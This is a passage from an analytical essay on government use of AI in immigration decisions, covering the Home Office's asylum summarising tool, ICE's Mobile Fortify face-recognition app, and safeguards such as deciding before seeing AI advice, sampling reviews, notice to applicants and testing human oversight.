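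Summaries that fail or raise a query go to a second review. Reviewers failed 30 of these 56 summaries, or 15 per cent of the original sample. If the second review is more careful than the first, 15 per cent may be the better estimate of the failure rate. The Home Office has not explained how it chose the sample. If the sample was random, the true rate is probably between about 10 and 20 per cent based on the second review, or 16 and 28 per cent based on the first. Both ranges are above the pilot's 9 per cent.

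The two checks also used different standards. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. In the later check, according to Illingworth, a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. Reviewers also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on this alone is not enough to fail it. An accurate, readable summary that omitted the main event in someone's claim could therefore pass, unless a reviewer judged it not useful.

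Open Rights Group objects that the specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of summaries. The Home Office has not said how many summaries the tool produced, and the group's percentage assumes about 70,000 cases in four months. That number is probably too high. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, puts the whole queue of undecided cases at about 58,500 in October 2025. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, for example, the specialists checked 1 per cent.

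A random sample of 203 gives about as good an estimate of the failure rate for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000, but the share checked matters a great deal to the applicants. Even if the specialists checked one summary in a hundred, the other 99 applicants depended on their own official to notice any mistake. Officials can report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15 per cent of 20,000 summaries were unfit for use, there were 3,000 of them. Officials may have noticed many of these and not reported them, but seven reports are no evidence that they noticed.

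The policy tool is now checked less than the summarising tool. In April 2026 Norris told parliament that specialists were continuing to test it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. Tuckett's inspectors, who visited before the summarising tool was rolled out, had found that the policy tool's effectiveness and reliability varied.

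Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have made the system faster. Monthly initial decisions after April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29 per cent. Saving minutes per transcript therefore need not shorten anyone's wait. The figures don't show that the tools caused the slowdown, because staff were leaving at a rate of 42 per cent a year in the period that Tuckett examined, and the ministry may have given officials different cases or targets.

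### How an omission can steer an official

Suppose the interviewer asks Daniel, on page 6 of the transcript, why he now says soldiers held him in March when he first said April. He explains the first interpreter's mistake with the calendar only on page 41, after questions about his family and journey.

According to the summary, Daniel described nine days in detention in March and had earlier given the month as April. Both statements are true, and an official could confirm them in the transcript. But she would start work on the file believing that Daniel had changed his story, and she might then doubt a letter from his editor that she would otherwise have accepted. When she used the policy tool to look up journalists, she might correctly learn that the army detains them, but conclude that Daniel had not shown he was one of those at risk.

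Nothing in this process recommended refusal. The summary proposes no outcome, so the official cannot override it and the ministry cannot count how often she follows it. She could sincerely say that she decided for herself. According to the legal opinion for Open Rights Group, both tools write new text and may "filter out" facts that officials are legally obliged to consider.

Reading the whole transcript would solve the problem if the official reached the explanation on page 41 with an open mind. Experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that she would. Someone who already believes that an account is inconsistent may read the explanation as an excuse. An official who conducted the interview herself is better placed, since she may remember the explanation. In Tuckett's survey, 73 per cent of decision-makers said that their units always or often used an "interview-decide" model,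 in which the interviewer presumably also decides the claim. But people typically leave the job after about 11 months, so some files must pass to colleagues who never met the applicant.

A summary could also help Daniel. A tired official without one might skim 50 pages and miss Daniel's explanation on page 41, while a good summary would put it in the first paragraph. The tool should therefore be compared with hurried human reading. The pilot tried to do this, but on a small scale and with the worst summaries removed.

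### What Daniel can correct

Daniel may correct the record of his interview, as Illingworth notes, but he never sees the summary or learns that it exists. Norris said in an April 2026 answer that the Home Office does not give asylum applicants details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that officials do not specifically tell applicants that AI is used.

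This leaves Daniel, who knows the case best, unable to catch the omission. He would notice at once that his explanation was missing, while the official would have to find it among 50 pages without knowing to look for it. If she refuses him, her letter may say that he gave inconsistent dates. He can answer that on appeal, but by then he has lost the first decision, and he still cannot tell whether she considered his explanation and disagreed with it or nobody considered it at all.

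In the legal opinion, lawyers writing for a campaigning organisation argue that the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully, partly because applicants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data. The opinion is not binding. Still, the complaint about correction is easier to prove than a complaint that Daniel's case received no meaningful human involvement, because it does not require showing that the tool decided anything.

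### The Home Office's answer

The Home Office says that trained officials decide every claim. Norris told parliament in April 2026 that the summarising tool cannot decide a claim, and that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. Existing quality checks include whether the official considered every document. Norris also said that all staff had to complete a general course called "AI for all" and that caseworkers received comprehensive training on the policy tool, although there was no standard operating procedure for using it. These answers came six months before Open Rights Group published its findings.

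Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that nobody requires caseworkers to check the tools' output against the original material. This is compatible with what Norris said, because an official can read every page without comparing it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen add that a human signature at the end cannot fix this, because the tools have already shaped what the official saw.

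It may be possible for the tool to save 23 minutes of reading while officials still read everything, though Illingworth finds these claims contradictory. The pilot's figures left about 49 minutes for the transcript, roughly a minute a page for a 50-page interview. Officials said the summary mostly refreshed their memory of the case, and people can read a document faster when they know what it is about. But the figures would be the same if half the officials read every page and half relied on the summary, so the average does not show that any official read the whole transcript.

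Working conditions make the second possibility hard to dismiss. In Tuckett's survey, 84 per cent of decision-makers said that senior managers put quantity first, and 2 per cent said quality. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent of decisions in the year to October 2025 met the satisfactory standard, against a target of 75 per cent. A rule that officials must read everything is less effective if their managers mainly measure how many decisions they make. These problems predate the summariser, which may even have attracted support because officials were short of time. Inspectors also found that some staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters, where the Home Office does not permit them, so banning the official tools would not necessarily keep AI out of the files.

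The Home Office says it has assessed the tools' effects on equality, but it has not published those assessments. It has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group, and it plans no independent audit. Alsherif and Deen report that it also told parliament it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, which asks departments for meaningful human control at the right stage. If a summary leaves out the decisive page, the right stage for that control is before the official forms a view of the applicant.

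In July 2025, the Home Office also announced a plan to use AI, after more testing, to estimate the ages of asylum seekers. The tool would provide a fact on which a person's status depends. American immigration officers already use an AI tool to identify people.

### From a face to a legal status

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the phone app Mobile Fortify, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers also use. The news outlet 404 Media revealed the app's existence in June 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which keeps a chronology of US immigration measures, draws on an internal privacy document to describe how the app works.

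An officer from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) photographs someone's face with an app, which sends the picture to a Customs and Border Protection service built to check travellers. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with the government's largest biometric database. When the app finds a match, it shows the officer biographical details and whether the person has a removal order. ICE does not let people decline. The government keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of citizens and of people for whom the app finds no match.

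Suppose an officer stops Marta, who was born in Arizona, and the app returns the record of a woman with a removal order. To conclude that he can detain her, he has to accept that the face in the record is Marta's, that the record has the right name, and that the status it lists for that person is correct and current. Face recognition provides evidence only for the first. Even a perfect match would mislead him if the file was old and the woman in it had since become a citizen.

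Even the first step is harder than it sounds, because of the number of records. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the app compares photographs with a bank of more than 200 million images. Suppose a program mistakes one stranger for another only once in a billion comparisons. At a passport gate, where it compares a traveller with one photograph, it would almost never confuse two people. But if it searched 200 million images of other people for a match to Marta, and each comparison carried that same small risk independently, the chance of at least one false match would be

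1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^200,000,000 ≈ 0.18

or nearly one search in five. These error rates are invented, and a real system can demand a closer resemblance or search a smaller set. But it then misses more true matches, and a poor photograph taken in the street makes both kinds of error more likely.

### What officials reportedly said about a match

The claim that ICE treats a match as conclusive comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He told 404 Media in October 2025, according to Common Dreams, that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He also said that when the app identifies someone as a foreigner, an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship", even a birth certificate.

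Thompson, a political opponent, was reporting what unnamed officials told him, and neither their exact words nor a written instruction to officers has appeared with his account. Later reports that ICE had told lawmakers this are not separate confirmation. But Thompson sat on the committee that oversees the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP, so he was in a position to hear it. When discussing its use of face recognition, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". CBP did confirm that its agents use the app.

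ICE would have some reason to look beyond a birth certificate, which has no photograph and might belong to someone else. An officer could reasonably ask Marta for a driving licence or check the birth record. It would be sensible to let him weigh the certificate against the match, but if he were allowed to ignore the certificate, he could stop investigating just when the evidence conflicted.

According to a November 2025 letter from a coalition of civil liberties groups (EPIC, 2025), CBP itself is more careful and checks other sources, such as federal identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. The letter also cites a 2023 Department of Homeland Security directive under which face recognition used for identification "may not be used as the sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement action. The groups asked the department whether the directive still applied. The Immigration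 Policy Tracking Project records a February 2026 WIRED report that the department had approved the app after removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

### Two names for one woman

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025, when authorities used ICE's facial recognition app on a woman they had already detained and it returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports this from a CBP official's testimony, which is stronger evidence than an outside critic's account. The two results also disprove the claim that a match is definitive, because at least one of them had to be wrong, whoever she was.

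One case is not enough to estimate how often the app is wrong. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used it 100,000 times in the field. If one use in 1,000 produced a false match, the app would have misidentified 100 people, and if one in 100 did, 1,000 people. Nobody can tell which figure is closer without knowing how often officers checked a result and found it wrong, and an officer who is allowed to ignore documents that contradict the app has little reason to check.

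The scans also affect people who are never arrested. Common Dreams describes a video from Chicago in which agents stopped two Hispanic teenagers on bicycles. A 16-year-old said he was a citizen but had only a school identity card, and an officer told him he could leave if he agreed to "do a facial". Whether he could go home depended on a search he could not inspect. ProPublica found that immigration agents had detained more than 170 citizens in 2025, in many cases after wrongly calling their documents false. It did not attribute those detentions to the app. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, said no citizens had been arrested or detained in the deportation campaign.

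### Local police

In November 2025, CBP launched a related app for local police who do immigration work under agreements with ICE. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let them go. It therefore recommends an outcome instead of only supplying a fact, and the officers who receive the recommendation don't mainly work on immigration law.

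*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to give potentially more than a thousand local agencies an app that searches hundreds of millions of images. Cox treats the app as separate from Mobile Fortify, but the trade publication BiometricUpdate thought it was probably the same app under another name. BiometricUpdate also found it unclear how police would be trained and whether anyone could challenge a false match. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the plan would draw police into immigration decisions they aren't trained to make.

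In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's chronology, which also covers court action, lists no ruling on the app up to June 2026.

### The federal rules on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for American federal agencies' use of such systems. Under it, an AI system is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. If an officer detains Marta because of a match, the app fits that description.

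The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely impact in writing, monitor them, and train their operators. Agencies must also ensure human oversight, offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and take account of feedback from users and the public. They had a year to adopt these practices, and were to stop using systems that did not comply unless they granted a waiver.

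The evidence about Mobile Fortify raises doubts on several of these points but does not settle whether the department complied. EPIC says that CBP and ICE privacy officers relied on existing privacy documents instead of assessing the app separately. One of those documents covered people whom ICE was already investigating or seeking to remove, but officers can scan anyone they meet. The department could still have tested the app's accuracy without a separate privacy assessment, which mainly examines how an agency collects and keeps data. Thompson alleged that ICE was using the app in ways its developers had never intended or tested.

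The reported practice departs from the memorandum most clearly in its human oversight. An officer who may treat the match as final does little more than operate the phone, even though he is present at every scan and a department could call that oversight. An appeal also does little for Marta if it begins after she is detained, particularly when at the start she was already holding the certificate that would have settled the matter.

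### Two officials, two failures

The official reading Daniel's file must consider all the evidence, but she may not notice that the summary has drawn her attention away from some of it. The officer who stops Marta knows the app's result and can see the document that contradicts it. According to Thompson, the officer may choose to disregard the document.

That choice could itself be a source of unfairness. An officer who may ignore a birth certificate may also accept it, and Thompson's account includes no rule for deciding between the two. An officer might accept the certificate of someone who speaks English without an accent and ignore Marta's, which would be selective adherence. The department could check for this by recording every case in which a person offered documents to dispute a match. A similar record would not reveal what happened to Daniel, because his official never knowingly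 chose the tool over the evidence.

Daniel has an official whose duty is to listen, but he doesn't know which part of his account she missed, so telling him about the summary would help him a good deal. Marta already knows about the scan and can explain why the app is wrong, but the officer she tells may not have to listen. More information about how the app works would not get her released.

The case for deference also differs. Whether two photographs show the same person is a factual question, and researchers can test a system's answers. If the app had performed well on photographs from the street, an officer could rightly give a match considerable weight until someone produced good evidence against the match. An official who relies on a summary defers to the system on which facts matter, and that depends on the law and the rest of the file. Better language models will probably leave out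 less, but deciding which omissions are important in Daniel's case will still require judgment.

Better face recognition would put fewer people in Marta's position. It would also make officers more confident in each match, and less inclined to look at the certificates of the people it still misidentified.

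## Which arrangements keep the official's judgment and the person's voice real?

Daniel's official needed to reach page 41 before forming a view of him, and Marta's officer needed a rule requiring him to look at her birth certificate. A general requirement that a human decide would have helped neither applicant, because a human decided both cases. More specific arrangements might have helped, but they take time and money, and several protect the official's judgment without giving the applicant a voice.

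### Automatic approval, human refusal

A ministry can let a program approve applications but leave every refusal to an official. This suits residence and citizenship, where many applicants plainly qualify and the government already holds the records that prove it. In January 2025 the Home Office began turning the temporary status of some EU citizens into permanent status by checking government records automatically, without waiting for them to apply. People whose residence can't be proved this way keep their temporary status and can still apply with other evidence. Canada's immigration department similarly uses software to find straightforward visitor visa applicants eligible. The software passes doubtful applications to officers and cannot refuse anyone.

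An applicant loses little when no official reads her successful application, since she has nothing left to explain and gets her answer sooner. Officials should also have more time for the files that need it.

But an official who sees only the files the program didn't approve may start to treat a file's arrival on her desk as a bad sign. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants qualify for residence, and the program approves 700 of them. Officials receive the other 300 files, and the share of applicants who don't qualify rises from a tenth to a third. The other 200 people should still get a permit. Many of them will have missed automatic approval because their records are thin. They may have worked for cash, spent years raising children or, like Leila, had an employer who filed late. People whose files go to officials also wait longer, so a ministry that uses this arrangement should publish waiting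 times for both groups.

Automatic approvals can be wrong too. If the ministry discovers a mistake four years later and withdraws the permit, it disrupts the life the holder has built in the meantime, which may be worse than an early refusal. A rule against withdrawing a status from an honest applicant over the ministry's own error would let people rely on an approval, but it would also let some stay who never qualified.

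### Discretion or impact

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate an individual decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion over the outcome nor a margin of judgment in applying the legal terms. Under section 24, an authority using automation must also consider relevant facts that the person puts forward and the automatic process would have missed. In Leila's case, the authority would have to consider a letter from the hotel's accountant about the late payroll.

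Discretion is an awkward test for which status decisions a government may automate. Refugees have a right to recognition, so on a strict reading asylum decisions involve no discretion and a parliament could authorise a program to make them, although few decisions need more human judgment. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI-based automation*, think it is almost impossible to separate discretionary decisions from the many others in which the law's wording leaves some room for interpretation. In their view, programmers usually build interpretations and discretionary choices into the software. They doubt that discretion could mark where automation should stop in Norway, which had already automated most individual tax decisions and more than 70 per cent of student loan applications. They would rather ask how much a system improves the administration's work.

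The German rule also restricts only full automation. A tool may still recommend refusal in a discretionary case, and an official may approve the recommendation in ninety seconds. The rule guarantees that an official takes part in the decision but does little to ensure that the official exercises judgment.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government issued in 2019, has departments answer a questionnaire that rates each system's impact from level one to level four. Level one covers decisions with brief, reversible effects, and level four covers those with permanent effects. Systems at levels one and two may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels three and four, people must step in at set points, and a person must make the final decision.

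Impact is a better guide than discretion here, because losing the right to live in a country is as serious under a rigid rule as under a flexible one. The weak point is that the department fills in the questionnaire about its own tool. The department might rate a sorting tool's impact as moderate because the tool refuses nobody, even if applicants in the slow queue wait a year longer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

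Officials can judge more independently of an AI tool if they record their own view before seeing its recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs by asking 199 people online to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once, while others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. As a group, the people who had to do one of these things followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it at once. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. Tired officials might therefore benefit less.

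A later study, *Who Goes First?* (2022), found a drawback to having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

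Deciding first is therefore a poor way to use a well-tested passport scanner, because officials would reject more of its correct answers. It makes more sense when judging credibility, where no tool has a proven record. Straight after the interview, Daniel's official could write down that the dates conflict and that Daniel blames the interpreter's calendar. She could then read the summary without adopting its view of him. A colleague who had not met Daniel would have to read the whole transcript first, which would take much of the time the summary was meant to save.

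A hurried official can defeat the arrangement by writing "not credible" as the first view in every case before reading the recommendation. But if officials take it seriously, the ministry gets a record of what they thought before the advice, which an ordinary override rate cannot provide. Suppose their first views differ from the tool's recommendation in 100 cases, and they switch to the tool's answer in 70. The ministry can then check whether most of those switches turned approvals into refusals and whether they mostly affected applicants from one country, but the arrangement gives Daniel no new chance to speak.

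### Reasons for accepting advice

A British immigration tool gives officials a small incentive to accept its recommendations. Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) applies preset "business rules" to immigration records and recommends what an official should consider next, such as detaining or removing someone. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, internal Home Office documents indicate that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

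In 2024, the Home Office told the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the tool only makes recommendations, and that staff may accept or reject them and have no targets for doing either. This is compatible with what Privacy International found, because having to explain rejections can discourage them even without targets. If each explanation takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 recommendations in a day spends an hour explaining why.

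Requiring officials to explain only when they reject the system's recommendation may be sensible, since those explanations can help managers find faulty rules. But managers don't learn why officials accepted the other recommendations, which is where automation bias would occur.

Requiring officials to give reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation removes the incentive to accept, but it takes time. An official who rejects 50 of 1,000 recommendations now writes 50 explanations, and under this rule she would write 1,000. A less time-consuming rule would ask for reasons in a random fifth of cases, after she has committed to an answer. She would write about 200 explanations, and neither answer would save her work. Anyone she decided to detain would still need a full statement of reasons, because the sample would cover only her internal note on the advice.

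The reasons should mention something in the file that the recommendation did not. Otherwise officials will paste the same sentence into every case or have a language model write one. No experiment on IPIC has measured how much officials' decisions would change if they had to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, so the Home Office would do best to introduce the requirement in some teams first and compare their results with those of the other teams.

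Requiring equal reasons would achieve less with a second tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises Privacy International's August 2025 complaint to the ICO, which objected that reviewers can only accept or reject the recommendation. The choice is typically between the ankle tag and a tracking device that the person carries. An automatically generated "harm score" also sets the minimum time the person must wear the tag. A reviewer with good reasons to think that someone needed no tracking at all would have no way to choose that outcome.

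### Checking finished decisions

A ministry can also check for careless decisions after they are made. The most informative check is to have a second official decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. The sample needs to include approvals. Otherwise, officials will learn that only lenient decisions go unchecked, and applicants will suffer if managers later reverse that leniency. To measure an error rate of around 5 per cent to within two percentage points, a ministry needs about 460 files, almost regardless of how many cases it decides. At three hours per file, the review would take 1,380 hours, which is less than one person's working year.

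The check works better for facts that someone can verify, such as dates of residence, than for judgments about Daniel's honesty. Sampling directly helps few applicants, and it protects the rest only if the ministry reopens similar cases when it finds a mistake.

Publishing override rates costs much less. But a low rate can come from an excellent tool or from inattentive staff, as the example of the four invented immigration offices showed. The rate becomes useful when the ministry publishes it beside the error rate from the sample and separates overrides that helped applicants from those that hurt them. It should never become a target, because officials told to override 5 per cent of recommendations would meet the quota, probably by overriding the ones that mattered least.

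Appeal results come from outside the ministry, which makes them harder for it to manipulate, but they cover an unrepresentative group. Suppose a ministry refuses 1,000 people, 400 appeal and 160 win. Tribunals have overturned 40 per cent of the refusals they heard, but no tribunal has reviewed the other 600. People without lawyers are less likely to appeal, and nobody appeals against an approval. Some appeals succeed because of evidence the first official never had.

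A ministry learns most from successful appeals by examining each one individually. If Daniel wins because of the interpreter's mistake, the ministry can check the transcript and see that the summary left out his explanation on page 41. It can then search other summaries for the same kind of omission. Galetta and Hofmann distinguish the lawfulness of a system from that of the individual decisions made with it, and note that problems with the decisions may indicate problems with the system. A ministry can trace such problems only if it keeps each summary and recommendation with the file.

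### Notice and access

Everything so far could happen without Daniel knowing that a tool was used in his case. Notice is the easiest remedy, because one paragraph in a letter is enough. Privacy International reports that people subject to IPIC were told nothing about its role in decisions about them. The Home Office also refused to tell the group which decisions the tool makes recommendations about, saying that migrants could submit false information to get better results. That might justify withholding exact thresholds, as with the weights in Leila's tool, but nobody can cheat a tool just by knowing that it is used in bail decisions.

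In *Automated Discrimination*, a report for Open Rights Group, Chiusi (2026) calls for a robust public register of government AI tools and lists IPIC among those the government is trialling or using. A register would have spared Privacy International much of its year of requests, and it would help lawyers notice patterns across clients. It would help Daniel less, because he needs to know, before the official decides, what the tool did in his case.

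The ministry could send the applicant the summary with the transcript and give him ten days to comment. He would cost less than a specialist who has never met him, and he would check it better. But he may need a translator and a lawyer, and some applicants would be too frightened to contradict an official document. Others might use the ten days to improve a false story, though the ministry could still compare it with the original transcript. The official should also have to answer each correction in writing, because if she only had to add it to the file, she could decide without reading it.

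The useful thing to disclose about a score or a flag is the data behind it, such as the months missing from Leila's tax record. Galetta and Hofmann likewise argue that an authority's reasons should detail the information and data it used, and that this is a precondition for any kind of human review. A reviewer who doesn't know that the decision depended on those months can't tell whether the accountant's letter explains the gap.

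A refusal letter can give specific reasons that played no part in the decision, because a language model can write a fluent letter for any refusal using details from the file. One safeguard is to have the official record the deciding facts before anyone drafts the letter, so that a court or reviewer can compare the letter with that record.

### A correction that reaches the record

An error in a government record can go uncorrected even when staff know about it. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced a border information system with Helios, a watch-list system that is not, as far as is known, an AI tool. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time, but border staff using Helios could not amend a record and had no dedicated way to ask the owner of the original data to do it. The Home Office also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which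 the regulator found made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting (ICO, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026).

In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had reported more than 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Such records could lead officers to wrongly detain travellers for extra checks or refuse them entry.

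These numbers show that a lack of reported errors does not mean a system is accurate. Before the reporting system existed, a manager who counted formal reports would have thought Helios nearly faultless. Counting messages in the inbox for bad asylum summaries may likewise understate how many summaries are bad.

An officer at the border could believe a traveller and still be unable to correct the record that would stop her again next month. So the person who reviews a case needs power over the outcome and a way to get the underlying data changed. Marta needs both. A rule requiring officers to check documents that contradict a match would protect her in the few minutes before an officer detains her on the street. But if nobody then separates her face from the other woman's removal order, the next officer will start from the same wrong result.

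Outside review is slower. A person can complain to the ICO about wrong data, but *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (Civil Service World, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator warned of a growing backlog and said it lacked the resources for "unprecedented" demand. In the Helios case it issued a reprimand, which it considered proportionate because the Home Office had begun to fix the problem. A reprimand may improve the system for later travellers, but it does not undo a missed flight or restore a lost job. Leila would benefit more from the right to have another official reconsider a refusal before it takes effect than from a complaint that succeeds two years later.

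### Testing oversight before relying on it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who with Chen ran the risk-score experiments described earlier, examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies make things worse by legitimising tools that would otherwise look unacceptable. For example, a minister who could not defend letting a flawed program refuse asylum claims can defend it if an official signs the refusals. The signature reassures the public and shifts the blame for any mistake to the official.

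Green would require an agency that wants to use a tool to first show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

His claim about what people can do is too broad to fit some of the evidence. The child-welfare hotline workers noticed when a score misstated the risk, and they had their own information to use. But this is a reason to accept his proposal, because oversight can work in one office and fail in another, so it has to be tested in the office that will use it.

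Such a test is feasible even for asylum, where nobody knows which applicants were truthful, because it measures only whether officials notice facts that testers have removed. A ministry could take 400 closed files and have specialists remove an important fact from 40 of the summaries. Officials would then decide the files under their normal time limits. If they noticed 8 of the 40 omissions, the ministry would know that its human check catches about a fifth of them. The main difficulty is that officials who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual, so the ministry would have to mix the files into ordinary work and intercept the decisions before they affected anyone's status.

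Repeating the test with different arrangements would show which ones are worth adopting. If officials who decided first caught 24 omissions and those who gave equal reasons caught 10, that result could settle the ministry's debate in favor of having officials decide first.

Public approval, the second stage of the proposal, is less dependable for status decisions. Most applicants cannot vote in the country that judges them, and voters may be happy with a tool that refuses too many of them. Open debate would at least force a ministry to publish its evidence, but it could not replace an applicant's rights to see and answer the case against them. Those rights should not depend on whether a majority likes the tool.

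### The cost of waiting

The obvious objection to extra checks is that each one may lengthen the wait for everybody already in the queue. Someone who does not know whether she may stay can't sensibly sign a lease, start a degree or bring her children to join her, so delay restricts her autonomy even if the eventual decision is perfect.

Safeguards that add a little time to each case can turn a shrinking backlog into a growing one. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, can decide 1,050, and has a backlog of 600. It will clear the backlog in a year. If new safeguards add 10 per cent to the time each case takes, the office can decide only about 955 a month. The backlog then grows by about 45 cases a month and reaches nearly 1,150 after a year.

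Besides defending speed, Galetta and Hofmann suggest that public authorities might sometimes be obliged to use automation to meet their constitutional duties. If a ministry could safely approve many people in a day, keeping them waiting for years would be hard to defend on grounds of autonomy.

But the safeguards don't all have to apply to every case. The ministry could approve clear applications automatically and keep the checks for possible refusals, where applicants have most to lose. If the office in the example approved 200 clear applications a month this way, officials would receive the other 800 and, even with the slower procedure, would clear the backlog in about four months. The real gain would be smaller, because this estimate assumes every case takes equally long and clear cases are usually quicker. Speed also has to be measured to the end of the case, since Daniel has not had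 a quick answer if he is refused in March and a tribunal overturns the refusal eighteen months later.

Where checks do cause delay, a government can make the wait less harmful by letting an existing permit continue until the decision, as Britain does for people who apply in time to extend their stay, and by letting applicants work meanwhile. Leila could then keep her job at the hotel while someone read all sixty pages. These measures don't help a person in detention, for whom an extra week of checking is another week locked up. The office should therefore decide his case first and release him if it can't finish the checks promptly.
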